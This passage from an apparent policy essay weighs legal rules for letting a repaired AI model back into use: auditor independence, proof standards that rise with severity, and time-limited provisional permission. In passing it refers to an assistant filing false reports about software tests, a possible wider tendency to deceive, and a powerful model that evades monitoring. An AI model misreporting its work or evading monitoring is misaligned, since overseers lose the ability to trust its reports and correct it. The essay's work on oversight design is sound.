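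The law would have to specify what developers must keep. Illinois requires a large developer to keep its audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, but doesn't require it to keep earlier versions of the model. Presuming the worst would be unfair when a developer has deactivated a dangerous version, as OpenAI did with the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A duty to store the old version securely, with access for approved testers, would avoid this problem.

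This rule's main weakness is that it doesn't decide the hardest cases. If the company hands over everything and the evidence still leaves an 83% chance that the fix worked, no presumption applies and the official needs another rule. The official also can't use the rule to get evidence that they don't know exists or that the company chose not to collect.

### A decision by an independent auditor

Under a third rule, the assistant could return only after an independent auditor confirmed the repair. None of the current laws gives auditors this power. This rule would suit a government with too few experts, and the auditor could examine trade secrets without publishing them.

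One weakness is that the company pays the auditor. California's SB 813 and Illinois both allow this but prohibit payments that depend on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to approve a repair, but an auditor who rejects one this year may still lose next year's contract.

Letting a company choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors review the same evidence and put the chance that the fix worked at 75%, 83% and 92%. A company that can learn their views informally will hire the third, and its assistant will pass a 90% standard that it would have failed with either of the others.

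The best evidence about this problem comes from audits of factory pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. When factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but about 59% actually did. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

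Judging a retrained model is harder than measuring smoke, so a second auditor would find it harder to catch a first auditor who was dishonest or careless. Random assignment may also be impractical while only a few organisations can do the work. But the same method of payment should work for AI audits. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its AI law, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way.

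### A standard that rises with severity

The standard of proof could also rise with the harm a failed fix would do relative to the harm of waiting. The law might require the company to make the official 75% sure that the fix worked before restaurants use the assistant for booking pages, and 99% sure before anyone uses it to run safety tests on a new model. An official who was 83% sure could let the assistant return to booking pages but not to safety testing.

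Current American laws have a much cruder version of this, in which catastrophic risks trigger most duties and lesser faults trigger almost none. A fault that could injure 40 people is below the threshold, however likely it is to recur. Extra tiers would cover such faults without treating every one as a potential catastrophe.

Someone has to classify the fault, often before anyone understands it. The company will argue that false reports about software tests are a minor nuisance. The official may suspect that they are the first sign of a more general tendency to deceive, which would belong in a higher tier. At 83%, the classification decides the case, so the two sides will argue about the tier instead of the evidence. Classifying uses instead of faults would help, because people can observe how customers use the assistant, but the company would then have to prevent riskier uses.

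### A provisional return

The official could instead let the assistant return for three months while the company checks the assistant's reports against the logs. The permission would expire unless the company showed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports were false. An 83% chance that the fix worked might be enough to justify this temporary permission. The company would still bear the burden of persuasion, but could meet it with evidence from ordinary use.

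An expiry date alone may not be enough. The EU gives some medicines a conditional authorisation that lasts only a year unless regulators renew it, which should in theory prevent a case like Makena's. In 2014 it authorised Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease, on this basis. Two later trials failed to confirm that the drug worked, but the EU kept renewing the authorisation, which lasted until March 2025. Patients had few alternatives, and many families wanted to keep the drug. Customers who depended on a repaired model might press for renewals too, so the law should state in advance which results would end the permission.

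Expiry can also be unfair to a small developer. If its customers give the assistant only 500 jobs in three months, and the assistant reports all of them accurately, the false-report rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n rule, so the permission would lapse. The official could extend the permission for developers with few customers, since their mistakes also do less harm.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that customers bear the risk while the company gathers evidence. That is tolerable if customers know about the fault, can undo the damage and have agreed to take part. It works poorly for a powerful model that evades monitoring, because the official would be relying on monitoring to find out whether the model still evades it.
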